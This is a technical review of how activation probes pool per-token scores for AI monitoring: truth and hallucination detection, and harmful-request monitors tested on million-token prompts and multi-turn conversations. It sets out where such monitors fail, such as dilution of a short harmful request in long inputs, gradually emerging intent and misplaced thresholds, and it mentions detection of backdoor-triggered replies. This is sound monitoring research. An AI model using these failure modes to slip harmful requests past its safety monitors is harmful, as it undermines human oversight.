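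Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755 on a set of conversations where McKenzie and colleagues' scored about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio think the most likely reason is that McKenzie and colleagues used a larger model. But McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter one, so size seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Bajwa and Poesio also used a compressed version of the model, fewer training examples and a mask that removed formatting markers. Removing the markers would have lowered the score if the activations at the markers after each message contained information about that message.

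### Weights that suit only one position

Training fits a probe's weights to the activations at certain positions, and the same weights may not work at other positions. Suppose a probe scores the final full stop at 2 in true statements and 0 in false ones, and scores every place name at 5. Reading only the full stop separates the statements perfectly, but taking the maximum over all tokens gives 5 for any statement that mentions a place, true or false.

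*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured the effect of such a mismatch using answers to factual questions and reviews of restaurants and shops. In the "maximum" column below, the weights were fitted to the last token, but the score is the highest over all tokens. For the mean, the researchers averaged the activations and fitted new weights to the averages.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum, last-token weights | Mean, new weights |
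|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

The mean did only a little worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though the improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review. If so, many tokens should contain a usable trace of it, and the maximum probably did worse on sentiment at least partly because the weights don't suit those tokens. The study also tried the maximum with weights fitted to averaged activations, which never beat the last token, but those weights don't match single tokens either.

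Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes fitted to the last token confidently labelled earlier tokens as true or false, before the statement had reached the words that determine whether it is true. Taking the maximum score across tokens would count those early scores as evidence.

The symbol at the end of a prompt seems to matter less than the text around it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted truth probes to prompts that ask whether a statement is correct and end with the cue "Answer:". Changing the colon to a full stop hardly changed the direction of the probe's weights, especially in later layers. Removing the whole cue brought the direction close to that of probes fitted to statements with no question.

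### A forbidden concept that fades or persists

The choice of tokens can also change what a study concludes about a network's layers. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied what happens to a concept when a model is told not to mention it. For example, they told the model to describe an arctic environment but not to mention a white bear. They trained probes for 17 such concepts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the probes' outputs, which are probabilities from 0 to 1, for the same requests with and without the instruction not to mention the concept.

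| Tokens read | Layer with the largest effect | Without the instruction | With the instruction | In later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | The effect fades |
| Mean of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | It persists through nearly all layers |
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | It is still 0.59 at the last layer |

Probing only the last token suggests that the forbidden concept disappears after a few layers, while probing the mean across tokens suggests that it remains almost to the end. Both results can be correct because they describe different positions. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the instruction briefly makes the concept easier to detect, and that later layers weaken it as the model prepares a reply that complies.

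But the tokens they averaged appear to include the instruction, which contains the words "white bear". This is the same kind of leak as a system prompt containing "deceptive". At layer 0, before any attention has taken place, the probe on the concept's own tokens can only be recognising the words, yet it already gave 0.80 with the instruction and 0.22 without it. It also gave 0.80 when the prompt asked the model to include the bear.

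Ramnauth and Scassellati still found an effect of 0.53 at the last layer when the prompts described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The name is therefore not the only cause, but a description in the prompt can also trigger the probe. Masking the prompt so that the probe reads only the model's reply would better test whether the concept stays active while the model writes.

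The early peak at the last token may also have occurred just because the concept's name was next to it. The example of a forbidding prompt ends with the concept's name, while the example that asks for the bear to be included ends with "in the description". At layer 3, prompts that asked for the concept to be included scored 0.37, no higher than prompts that never mention it.

### Reading the exact answer

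When a reply contains one short answer to a factual question, a probe often detects errors best by reading the tokens of the answer itself. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* defines the exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the reply is correct, ignoring anything that follows. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers used another language model to find them.

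The table shows how well probes separated correct from incorrect replies, measured by AUROC. For each position, the probe read the layer that worked best on separate validation data.

| Model | Questions | End of question | Last token of reply | Last token of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
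| Llama 3 8B | Trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes that read the answer had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.18 higher than probes that read the last token of the reply. The last token of the answer worked better than the first, and about as well as the token right after the answer. This is strong evidence that the end of a long reply is often a poor place to read. Reading the answer doesn't produce a general error detector, however, because probes trained on one kind of task did poorly on tasks that required different skills.

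Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found the opposite within false passages, where the first token carried the strongest signal. The two findings are compatible if they come from measuring different things. Snel and Oh report higher entropy at the first token, meaning the model spread its predictions over more alternatives. Once the model has written the start of a wrong name, the rest is often predictable, so the entropy drops. A probe on the activations may still do better at the end, where the network has processed the whole name.

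A probe that reads only the answer can still depend on the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) prevented all later tokens from attending to a question's key words in 12 language models. This reversed the probe's prediction for some answers and changed almost nothing for others. The same division appeared when they removed the question and gave the model only the answer. Answers for which the prediction depended on the question were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. They found similar patterns when they read other tokens, so the division does not depend on the exact-answer mask.

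The main practical difficulty is locating the answer within the reply. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, point out that this requires either the correct answer for comparison, which a monitor doesn't have, or a second language model, which adds computation. They read the last token of the first sentence instead. This consistently worked better than reading the last token of the whole reply, and cutting replies off after the first sentence improved every detection method they tested. They attribute the gain to the poor quality of many endings, where the model repeats itself, contradicts itself or drifts off the subject. The rule relies on the answer being in the first sentence, so it would be a bad choice for a model that reasons at length before answering.

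### Replies without a single answer

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect replies that make claims not supported by a set of source passages. A separate language model reads the passages, the question and the finished reply, and the probe uses that model's activations. The probe's mask excludes the tokens of the passages and the question. These tokens come before the reply, so their activations are the same whether or not the reply is faithful to the passages.

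An exact-answer mask would not suit a summary, which has no single answer. Rathmayr and colleagues instead take the mean over the reply's tokens, and their probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. They also tested a separate detector that scores each token of the reply and keeps the highest score. Alone it reached 0.864, but averaging its score with the best probe's gave 0.924. The two probably make different mistakes, perhaps because the mean dilutes a short unsupported claim in a long reply. But the detector is also a different model, trained on marked passages, so the gain may not come from the difference in pooling.

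The mean is also useful for measuring how much of a text concerns a concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* built ten-sentence paragraphs with different numbers of sentences about environmental, social or governance matters. The mean-pooled score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of relevant sentences. The correlation was 0.61 to 0.89 for probes that used whichever pooling rule best classified single sentences. A rule that detects a concept well may therefore be worse at measuring its extent.

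The weight given to each token can also be learned in training. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, using children's stories labelled by theme, topic, style and narrative feature. A plain average over tokens did poorly, probably because it included too many uninformative ones. Softmax weights often concentrated on a single token. The best results by far came from making each token's weight a linear function of its activation, without requiring the weights to add up to 1.

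In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes to combine every token at every layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On a collection of toxic and harmless prompts, fixed pooling had an F1 of 73.5%, a simple learned weighting 80.5%, and a larger attention probe 84.5%. The order was the same with two other models. We can't attribute these gains to token selection alone, because the probes also learned to weight the layers and the largest had 35 million parameters.

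The simple weighting could not have picked out a very short trace in a long text. It limits each attention logit to the range from −1 to 1, so no token can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a 20-token trace could receive at most 13% of the total weight.

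## Long inputs: short passages averaged away

Most of the language-model tests described so far used fairly short texts. A deployed model can also receive an entire codebase that contains one harmful request. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and at that length a 1,000-token request is 0.1% of the input. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both compared pooling rules for monitoring prompts in which the harmful part may be this small.

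### One set of weights, scored in two ways

Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained probes to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They used about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them harmless. They compared the probes, which read a large Claude model's activations, with smaller Claude models they had trained as classifiers. They measured performance by AUROC over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% only, the range that matters most for a monitor.

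The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the large model. The moving-average probe did much better, performing between classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much. Both probes have the same weights and differ only in how they score a prompt. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution in long prompts.

Suppose harmless tokens score −4, harmful tokens score 4, and a prompt has 20 harmful tokens out of 1,000. The mean score is −3.84, compared with −4 for a harmless prompt. Mapping these means to the range from 0 to 1 gives 0.021 and 0.018. The moving average maps each token's score to that range before averaging, and it reaches about 0.98 by the end of the harmful passage.

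The new rule therefore discounts distant tokens and also limits how far a strongly negative token can pull the score down. The comparison doesn't show how much each change helped, or how the gain depends on prompt length. The researchers also chose stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, partly because the moving average needed it, so a mean probe tuned separately might have done somewhat better.

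The suffix probe, which reads the last token of an appended question about harmful content, did about as well as the moving average. It needed separate training, and the extra tokens add roughly 3% to the compute needed to run the model.

### From short prompts to 900,000 tokens

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published a much more demanding test, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set contained 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

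The long test combined coding requests with whole code repositories until the prompts approached Gemini's context limit. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set that contained only short prompts. They used the same set to choose the threshold, with a rule that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than missed attacks.

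### How MultiMax and windowed attention work

Both new designs start from an attention probe. A small neural network first converts the activation at each token j into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. The probe usually has ten heads, and each head h has its own value vector vₕ and attention vector qₕ.

MultiMax ignores qₕ when it scores a prompt:

1. Each head computes the value vₕ · yⱼ at every token.
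2. Each head keeps only its highest value.
3. The probe adds up these highest values.

The score is therefore

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

The heads can take their values from different tokens, even ones hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. Adding harmless text can raise the score but can't lower it.

Windowed attention keeps qₕ and uses it only among neighbours. For one head, it works as follows:

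1. The head computes a value and an attention weight at every token.
2. For each block of 10 consecutive tokens, it divides the weighted sum of the values by the sum of the weights.
3. It moves the block along by one token at a time and keeps the highest result.

Suppose one token has a value of 8 and the rest have values of 0. If its attention logit is 2 higher than the others, it gets 45% of the weight in its window, for a score of 3.6. Attention over all 900,000 tokens would give a score of about 0.00007. If its logit is 2 lower than the others, the window score is only 0.12. MultiMax gives 8 in both cases, so it can raise a false alarm over a token that would have received very little attention weight.

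### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged. The MultiMax row uses a probe trained with ordinary attention, while the windowed probe used its windows in both training and evaluation.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
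| Mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention | 8.35% | 1.88% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long data | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the mean and ordinary attention probes miss nearly all the harmful prompts, while the moving average and MultiMax probes catch nearly all of them but also flag many harmless ones. Only the probes in the last two rows have low rates of both errors.

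Small differences between the rows mean little. Most of the miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, in which case 3.03% would be 7 missed attacks and 1.73% would be 4. The figures for the probe trained on long data don't fit the same totals, which suggests that it was tested on a somewhat different set of prompts.

Training on long data is also expensive. It cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The windowed probe got similar results after training only on short prompts. It also did almost as well as ordinary attention on standard classification tasks where the training and test texts came from the same source, with a median AUROC within 0.005.

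A single summary score can hide the failure on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues' overall test error, which gives false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight, is 3.53% for the ordinary attention probe and 8.63% for the moving-average probe, even though the ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

### Lost signal or a misplaced threshold

Because the thresholds came from short prompts, a high miss rate in the table can mean either a lost signal or a misplaced threshold.

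Averaging seems to lose the signal itself. Under the simple noise model, a 200-token request that adds 2σ to each token's score has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.42 when averaged over 900,000 tokens. Even with a threshold chosen for that length, the probe would catch only about 3% of such attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The measured results are consistent with this: the mean probe caught 0.87% of the long attacks and flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts. If the threshold were the only problem, a threshold low enough to flag some harmless prompts should have caught many more attacks. However, these rates represent only two caught attacks and four flagged harmless prompts, and those four may have been unusual.

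A better threshold could help the ordinary attention probe more. It caught 12% of the long attacks and flagged none of 812 harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks, although the published figures don't show how many. Kramár and colleagues' own results show attention probes triggering too rarely on long inputs, although they say these probes trigger too often.

With the moving average and MultiMax, the threshold was too low for the longer inputs. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found the same effect in a detector that looks for malicious instructions in documents and keeps the highest score from any window. At a fixed threshold, its false alarms rose with document length, but it still ranked malicious 2,000-word documents above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. In the Gemini test, false alarms rose less than they would if the scores were independent,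 perhaps because most code looks nothing like an attack and neighbouring scores are correlated.

Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds by a rule that penalised false alarms even more heavily. MultiMax then flagged 3.82% of long harmless prompts instead of 43.97%, and still missed only 2.16% of long attacks. Under the same rule, the mean probe missed every long attack. A misplaced threshold probably caused most of MultiMax's original false alarms, although the stricter rule may also have selected a different one of the 100 trained versions.

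On short prompts, the stricter threshold raised the share of attacks that MultiMax missed from 8.35% to 24.13%. No single threshold worked well for this probe on both short and long prompts.

Training also affects how well MultiMax works. With the original thresholds, a probe trained with the maximum from the start flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts. One trained with windowed attention flagged 1.85% and missed 1.73% of long attacks. A likely reason is that ordinary attention training doesn't penalise high values at tokens with little attention weight. Those values count in full when MultiMax drops the weights.

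These results are unstable, though. A version with 20 heads, also trained with the maximum, flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. Probes scored by MultiMax varied widely with the random starting point, so Kramár and colleagues preferred windowed scoring, even though one MultiMax probe had a slightly lower overall error.

### Tests that remove the threshold

AUROC shows more directly whether the signal is lost. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects replies caused by a hidden trigger. Instead of activations, it uses a score at each token based on whether the model accepts a smaller model's guess. Averaging the scores over the whole reply gave an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the triggered replies lowered the AUROC to 0.54, which is close to chance, so no threshold could have separated them well from normal replies. Averaging only the first 8 tokens gave 0.94, and text added later can't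 affect that score. This rule works because the sign appears at the start of the reply, which isn't guaranteed for other behaviours.

Length can also make detection worse before pooling, by changing the activations themselves. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a detector that compares a text's last-token activation with those of 100 stored examples and classifies the text by a vote among the 13 nearest. The stored examples had at most 256 tokens. Averaged over two models, the AUROC for harmful content was 0.742 on texts of that length and 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens.

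Replacing the stored examples with longer ones raised the second figure to 0.722. Most of the loss therefore came from comparing long texts with short examples. Ronchetti then scored the activation at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the AUROC to 0.828.

Ronchetti attributes this last gain to less dilution. But a separate text classifier detected the harmful topic about equally well in the first, middle and last parts of these texts, so the harm was probably not confined to a short passage. Reading several positions may instead have helped by giving the detector more than one chance to detect the harm.

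The same change made it harder to detect false answers about a passage, lowering AUROC on long texts from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came at the end, so activations at earlier positions couldn't contain information about it.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effect of dilution from that of length more directly. They tested 15 safety classifiers, language models that judge whether a text is safe. In one set of tests, they surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text. In another, they repeated the passage until the text was the same length.

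| Text around the unsafe passage | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85% | 68% |

Length alone lowered detection somewhat, but dilution lowered it much more. When the rest of the input was filler, the token that produces the verdict in six of the classifiers gave the unsafe passage 3 to 5 times less attention at the longest length than at the shortest. Running these six models on only the unsafe passage raised their average detection rate from 48% to 70%, while running them on an equal amount of filler lowered it to 24%.

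These classifiers are not probes, but a probe that reads only the last token also relies on the network to carry the evidence to that token. If the network's attention has already diluted the evidence, a different pooling rule can help only by reading earlier positions. Model size may matter too. In the Gemini study, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

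### When intent emerges over several turns

The long attacks contain a harmful request that would be recognisable on its own. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations in which the harmful intent became clear only over several turns, along with harmless conversations on similar cybersecurity topics. In the table below, each of the last two columns shows the average of the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate, so guessing would give 50%.

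| Probe | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Average error, multi-turn | Average error, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.32% | 8.20% | 35.8% | 49.8% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% | 19.6% | 43.9% |
| Moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% | 40.4% | 7.6% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention | 2.70% | 70.49% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 26.25% | 11.48% | 18.9% | 2.1% |
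| Attention, trained on long data | 29.34% | 4.92% | 17.1% | 1.3% |

The moving average, which ranked third on long inputs, falls to last. Ordinary attention rises from fifth to third and almost matches the windowed probe, which no longer has a clear advantage. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 61 harmless conversations, so the top three are too close to rank.

The stricter threshold helps to explain the two worst results. It lowers MultiMax's average error from 36.6% to 20.4%, so the threshold again caused much of that probe's error. The moving average barely improves, still flagging 67% of the harmless conversations and missing 13% of the attacks. Its highest-scoring three-token stretch seems to be a poor indicator of whether a conversation about security is malicious. A harmless conversation can contain phrases that would look suspicious in isolation, and it may differ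 from an attack in how its turns fit together.

Every probe in the table does far worse here than the best ones do on long inputs. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so pooling may not be the main reason.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that maxima and softmax weights rely too heavily on a few high-scoring tokens, which causes false alarms when experts use sensitive terms for legitimate reasons. They changed the training loss so that a high score requires support from several windows. On conversations about biology, their probe did better than the mean, ordinary attention and Kramár and colleagues' windowed attention. These conversations and the chemical ones they also tested averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the probes' results were much closer,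 and theirs did slightly worse than the best of the others.

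## Training when the label covers more than the concept

A monitor that stops a reply as soon as it turns harmful has to score each token as it arrives. Its training labels usually apply to whole conversations, because marking harmful words one by one takes far more work. These labels also cover a lot of harmless text. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge every sentence in about 12,800 harmful replies, and it judged only 46% of the sentences harmful.

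### Two conversations with the same opening

Suppose two conversations begin with the same 500 tokens about chemistry homework, then one turns to making a weapon while the other stays on the homework. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the two openings have identical activations. A probe must give both openings the same output p, its estimate of the probability of harm.

The usual loss for a yes-or-no label, binary cross-entropy, is −ln p for a token labelled harmful and −ln(1 − p) for a token labelled harmless. If every token takes the label of its conversation, each position in the shared opening contributes

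−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later study from Anthropic, use this case to explain why they changed the loss.

More generally, if a share q of the training conversations that start this way become harmful, the probe's best output on the opening is q. The probe learns to forecast whether a conversation will become harmful, while the monitor is meant to detect harm that has already appeared. The forecast also depends on how many of the training conversations are harmful. Half of them may be, but very few real conversations are, so 0.5 would be far too high for a homework question.

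Li and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch in fine-tuned language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete replies, then had it judge unfinished replies after every token. Its average F1 over harmful and harmless replies fell from 92.8% to 78.6%, and it flagged 37% of the harmless ones. Some of these false alarms probably arose because the model could raise one at every token. But a model of the same size, trained on labels for both tokens and replies, also judged replies token by token and reached an F1 of 97.5%, so repeated judging can't explain the whole drop.

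### One label for a bag of tokens

In multiple-instance learning, a bag is a group of items that share one label. In an early example from drug research, a molecule can take many shapes, and an experiment may show that the molecule has an effect without showing which shape is responsible. When a whole conversation has one label, the conversation is the bag and its tokens are the items.

The standard assumption in *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) is that a positive bag contains at least one positive item and a negative bag contains none. Under this assumption, the two chemistry conversations that caused problems under the ordinary loss help the probe locate the harm. Every token in the harmless conversation is negative, including the opening it shares with the harmful one. The harmful conversation must contain at least one positive token, which therefore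 has to come after the opening.

When one flagged token is enough to mark a whole conversation as harmful, even rare mistakes on harmless text are serious. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a classifier that is wrong about 1% of the items in every negative bag (a group with no positive items) gets every negative bag wrong. In a harmless reply of 2,000 tokens, 1% is 20 false alarms, and one is enough to stop the reply. Mistakes on harmful text can go unnoticed, because a probe that flags the wrong token in a harmful conversation still labels the conversation correctly. High accuracy on conversations therefore doesn't show that a probe will stop a reply at the right place.

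The assumption also fails when no single item is enough to establish the concept. For example, one car in a photograph can't show that there is a traffic jam. Harmful intent that emerges over several turns of a conversation may be another example.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad turned bag labels into token labels in three stages. They fitted a classifier to whole statements, relabelled the highest-scoring tokens in the positive statements as positive and all other tokens as negative, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. Across 16 language models, a similar classifier trained only on last tokens did about as well as theirs on the last token, but it got worse when scoring the whole statement, while theirs did not. However, they allowed positive labels only on the words that determine whether a statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Those words are easy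 to find in statements built from a template but much harder in a conversation.

### Weighting the loss towards suspicious passages

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* needs no token labels. Training computes the loss for each conversation in three steps:

1. At each position t, average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. Call the result z̄ₜ.
2. Give each position a weight wₜ proportional to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), with the weights adding up to 1. Here τ is a temperature, not a detection threshold.
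3. Compute the binary cross-entropy between the conversation's label and each z̄ₜ, after mapping z̄ₜ to a probability, and add up the weighted results.

The averaging assumes that harm lasts for more than a few tokens. If ordinary tokens score −4, a single harmful token among 16 would have to score above 60 to bring the average above 0. If harmful tokens score 4, at least 9 of the 16 would have to be harmful.

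The weights account for the harmless opening. Suppose the average score is −4 at each of 980 positions in a conversation and 4 at each of 20 others. The table gives the loss for these scores under each possible label.

| Temperature | Loss if the label is harmful | Loss if the label is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3.94 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 3.95 |
| Close to 0 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

At a very high temperature, all positions have equal weight, which makes the loss poorly suited to training a monitor. A probe that correctly finds 20 harmful positions among 980 harmless ones gets a large penalty, while a false alarm of the same length gets almost none. At τ = 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, the penalties are roughly reversed.

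When the temperature is close to zero, only the passage with the highest average score affects the loss. That suits a monitor that stops at the first alarm, but each conversation then updates the probe through one short passage, and early in training the choice of passage may be arbitrary. A temperature of 1 reduces this risk. If all the scores start near 0, they get nearly equal weight, and the loss concentrates on particular passages only as the scores spread out.

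The probe can't avoid the penalty by scoring everything as harmless. The weights depend on differences between scores, so if every position in a harmful conversation averages −4, all have equal weight and the loss is 4.02. The weighting must also keep the sign of the scores, because weighting positions by absolute score would again penalise confident low scores in a harmless opening.

McKenzie and colleagues also used softmax weights, but to combine the scores into one prediction per conversation. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the losses of many separate predictions, because their probe has to predict throughout a reply.

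They tested averaging and weighting, separately and together, on a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The test set had about 7,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither change missed the largest number of harmful answers. Each change helped on its own, and the probe with both did best, missing harmful answers in about 1.4% of attempts. Averaging over windows of about 16 tokens worked better than not averaging or using much longer windows.

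The combination also beat a loss based on the highest average so far. That loss helps with harmless text after a harmful passage, because the maximum stays high. But if it applies at every position, as the formula suggests, it doesn't help with the opening, where no harmful passage has raised the maximum yet. A harmful and a harmless conversation with the same opening still push the probe's output there towards 0.5.

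These comparisons are good evidence that the new loss makes a better monitor. They don't show how much of the gain comes from how the loss treats harmless openings, because weighting also makes training more like deployment, where a single high score is enough to stop a reply.

### When technical words cause the peaks

He and colleagues blame many false alarms on a few high-scoring technical words. For example, the softmax-weighted probe flagged a request from a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola". The earlier training data already included many harmless conversations on the same subjects, so adding more might not fix this.

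Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and computes one loss from that average. They intend this to make the probe rely on evidence from several parts of the text, but the formula doesn't guarantee that, because a window ends at every position and the selected windows can overlap. Eight consecutive windows cover only 16 + 7 = 23 tokens, while eight non-overlapping ones would cover 128.

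The overlap also weakens the protection against isolated peaks. One high-scoring token appears in 16 consecutive windows, so if the scores around it are level, it raises all eight selected windows equally, and averaging them protects no better than taking the highest. The same is true of a run of up to nine high-scoring tokens, because eight windows can contain the whole run.

The second change is a penalty on uneven scores in harmless conversations:

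V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ.

The weight pₜ rises from 0 to 1 as z̄ₜ rises, and μ is the average of z̄ₜ weighted by pₜ. Training adds 0.01 × V to the loss, which flattens the scores across the whole text. He et al. say this makes neighbouring scores agree, but V does not depend on the order of the windows.

The penalty excludes harmful conversations because the harm may appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up. In tests on chemistry, applying the penalty to all conversations removed its small benefit.

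The next table shows AUROC on biology as a percentage, computed over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Softmax-weighted loss | Eight highest windows | Eight highest windows with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.35 | 78.83 | 82.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.87 | 77.72 | 80.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.53 | 82.87 | 84.62 |

He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-positive rate. They seem to mean percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they report alongside it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. Ordinary AUROC rose by only 0.81 points, from 97.40% to 98.21%, so it barely reflects an improvement that would matter a great deal in monitoring.

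Most of the gain comes from the eight windows, even though they may all lie in one passage. This is possibly because the softmax-weighted loss never fully stops penalising harmless text in harmful conversations. In the earlier example with τ = 1, the 980 harmless positions still account for about four fifths of the remaining loss of 0.08, and their share would grow in a longer conversation. The eight-window loss excludes them. Repeating the test with non-overlapping windows would show whether evidence from separate passages adds anything.

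The results partly support the explanation about technical words. On Qwen3, the full method gained 7 points over the softmax-weighted loss on a test set whose harmless examples were ordinary conversations, and 32 points on one whose harmless conversations were also about biology. But on 448 harmless prompts that put biological terms in innocent settings, such as crossword clues, all the probes did worse than in the main tests. The new probe's AUROC was only 1.5 points higher than the softmax-weighted probe's on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3. It still raised false alarms when players asked for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

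On the general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, He and colleagues report that their probe was at most 1.4 points behind the best one on the same logarithmic measure. Averaging their six published results for each model gives a larger gap, with an ordinary attention probe ahead by 3.2 points on Llama, 2.4 on Qwen3 and 4.4 on Gemma 2. The researchers suggest that short texts and loosely defined labels caused the gap. Length alone seems an unlikely cause, since 300 tokens leave plenty of room for eight windows. The eight windows may leave out too much of the conversation.

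In deployment, the probe uses a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1, for an effective length of 19 positions. It does not require eight high windows. Higher weights, which shorten the average, gave worse results. Because 0.1 was the lowest weight tested, an even longer average might work better.

### Labels for particular words

More precise labels avoid much of the guesswork. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long replies. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web, mark each name, date and citation, and label it as supported or not. Half of the marked spans were at most 5 tokens long, and 90% were at most 13.

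Even a short span can be longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The loss therefore combines two parts:

L = (1 − ω) × (loss at every token) + ω × (loss at the highest-scoring token in each marked span).

Tokens inside marked spans count ten times as much as other tokens in the first part, because there are far fewer of them. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first, every token in "born in 2002" is labeled "false", which gives the probe many examples. By the end, one high-scoring token is enough for a false span, but all the tokens in a true span must still score low.

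The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The LoRA version also trains small additions to the network, so it is more than a probe.

| Test | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA version, AUROC | Linear probe, errors caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% |
| Long medical replies | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% |

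A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary reached only 0.714 on long factual replies. This comparison shows that the probes are useful, but not how much the span labels help.

The long-reply tests are also easier than monitoring. They give the probe the boundaries of each marked item and take the highest score inside it, so a false alarm on an unmarked word doesn't count. Training also stops penalizing these false alarms once ω reaches 1, because the loss then excludes unmarked words. The mathematics test is closer to real monitoring, since it takes the highest score anywhere in the solution.

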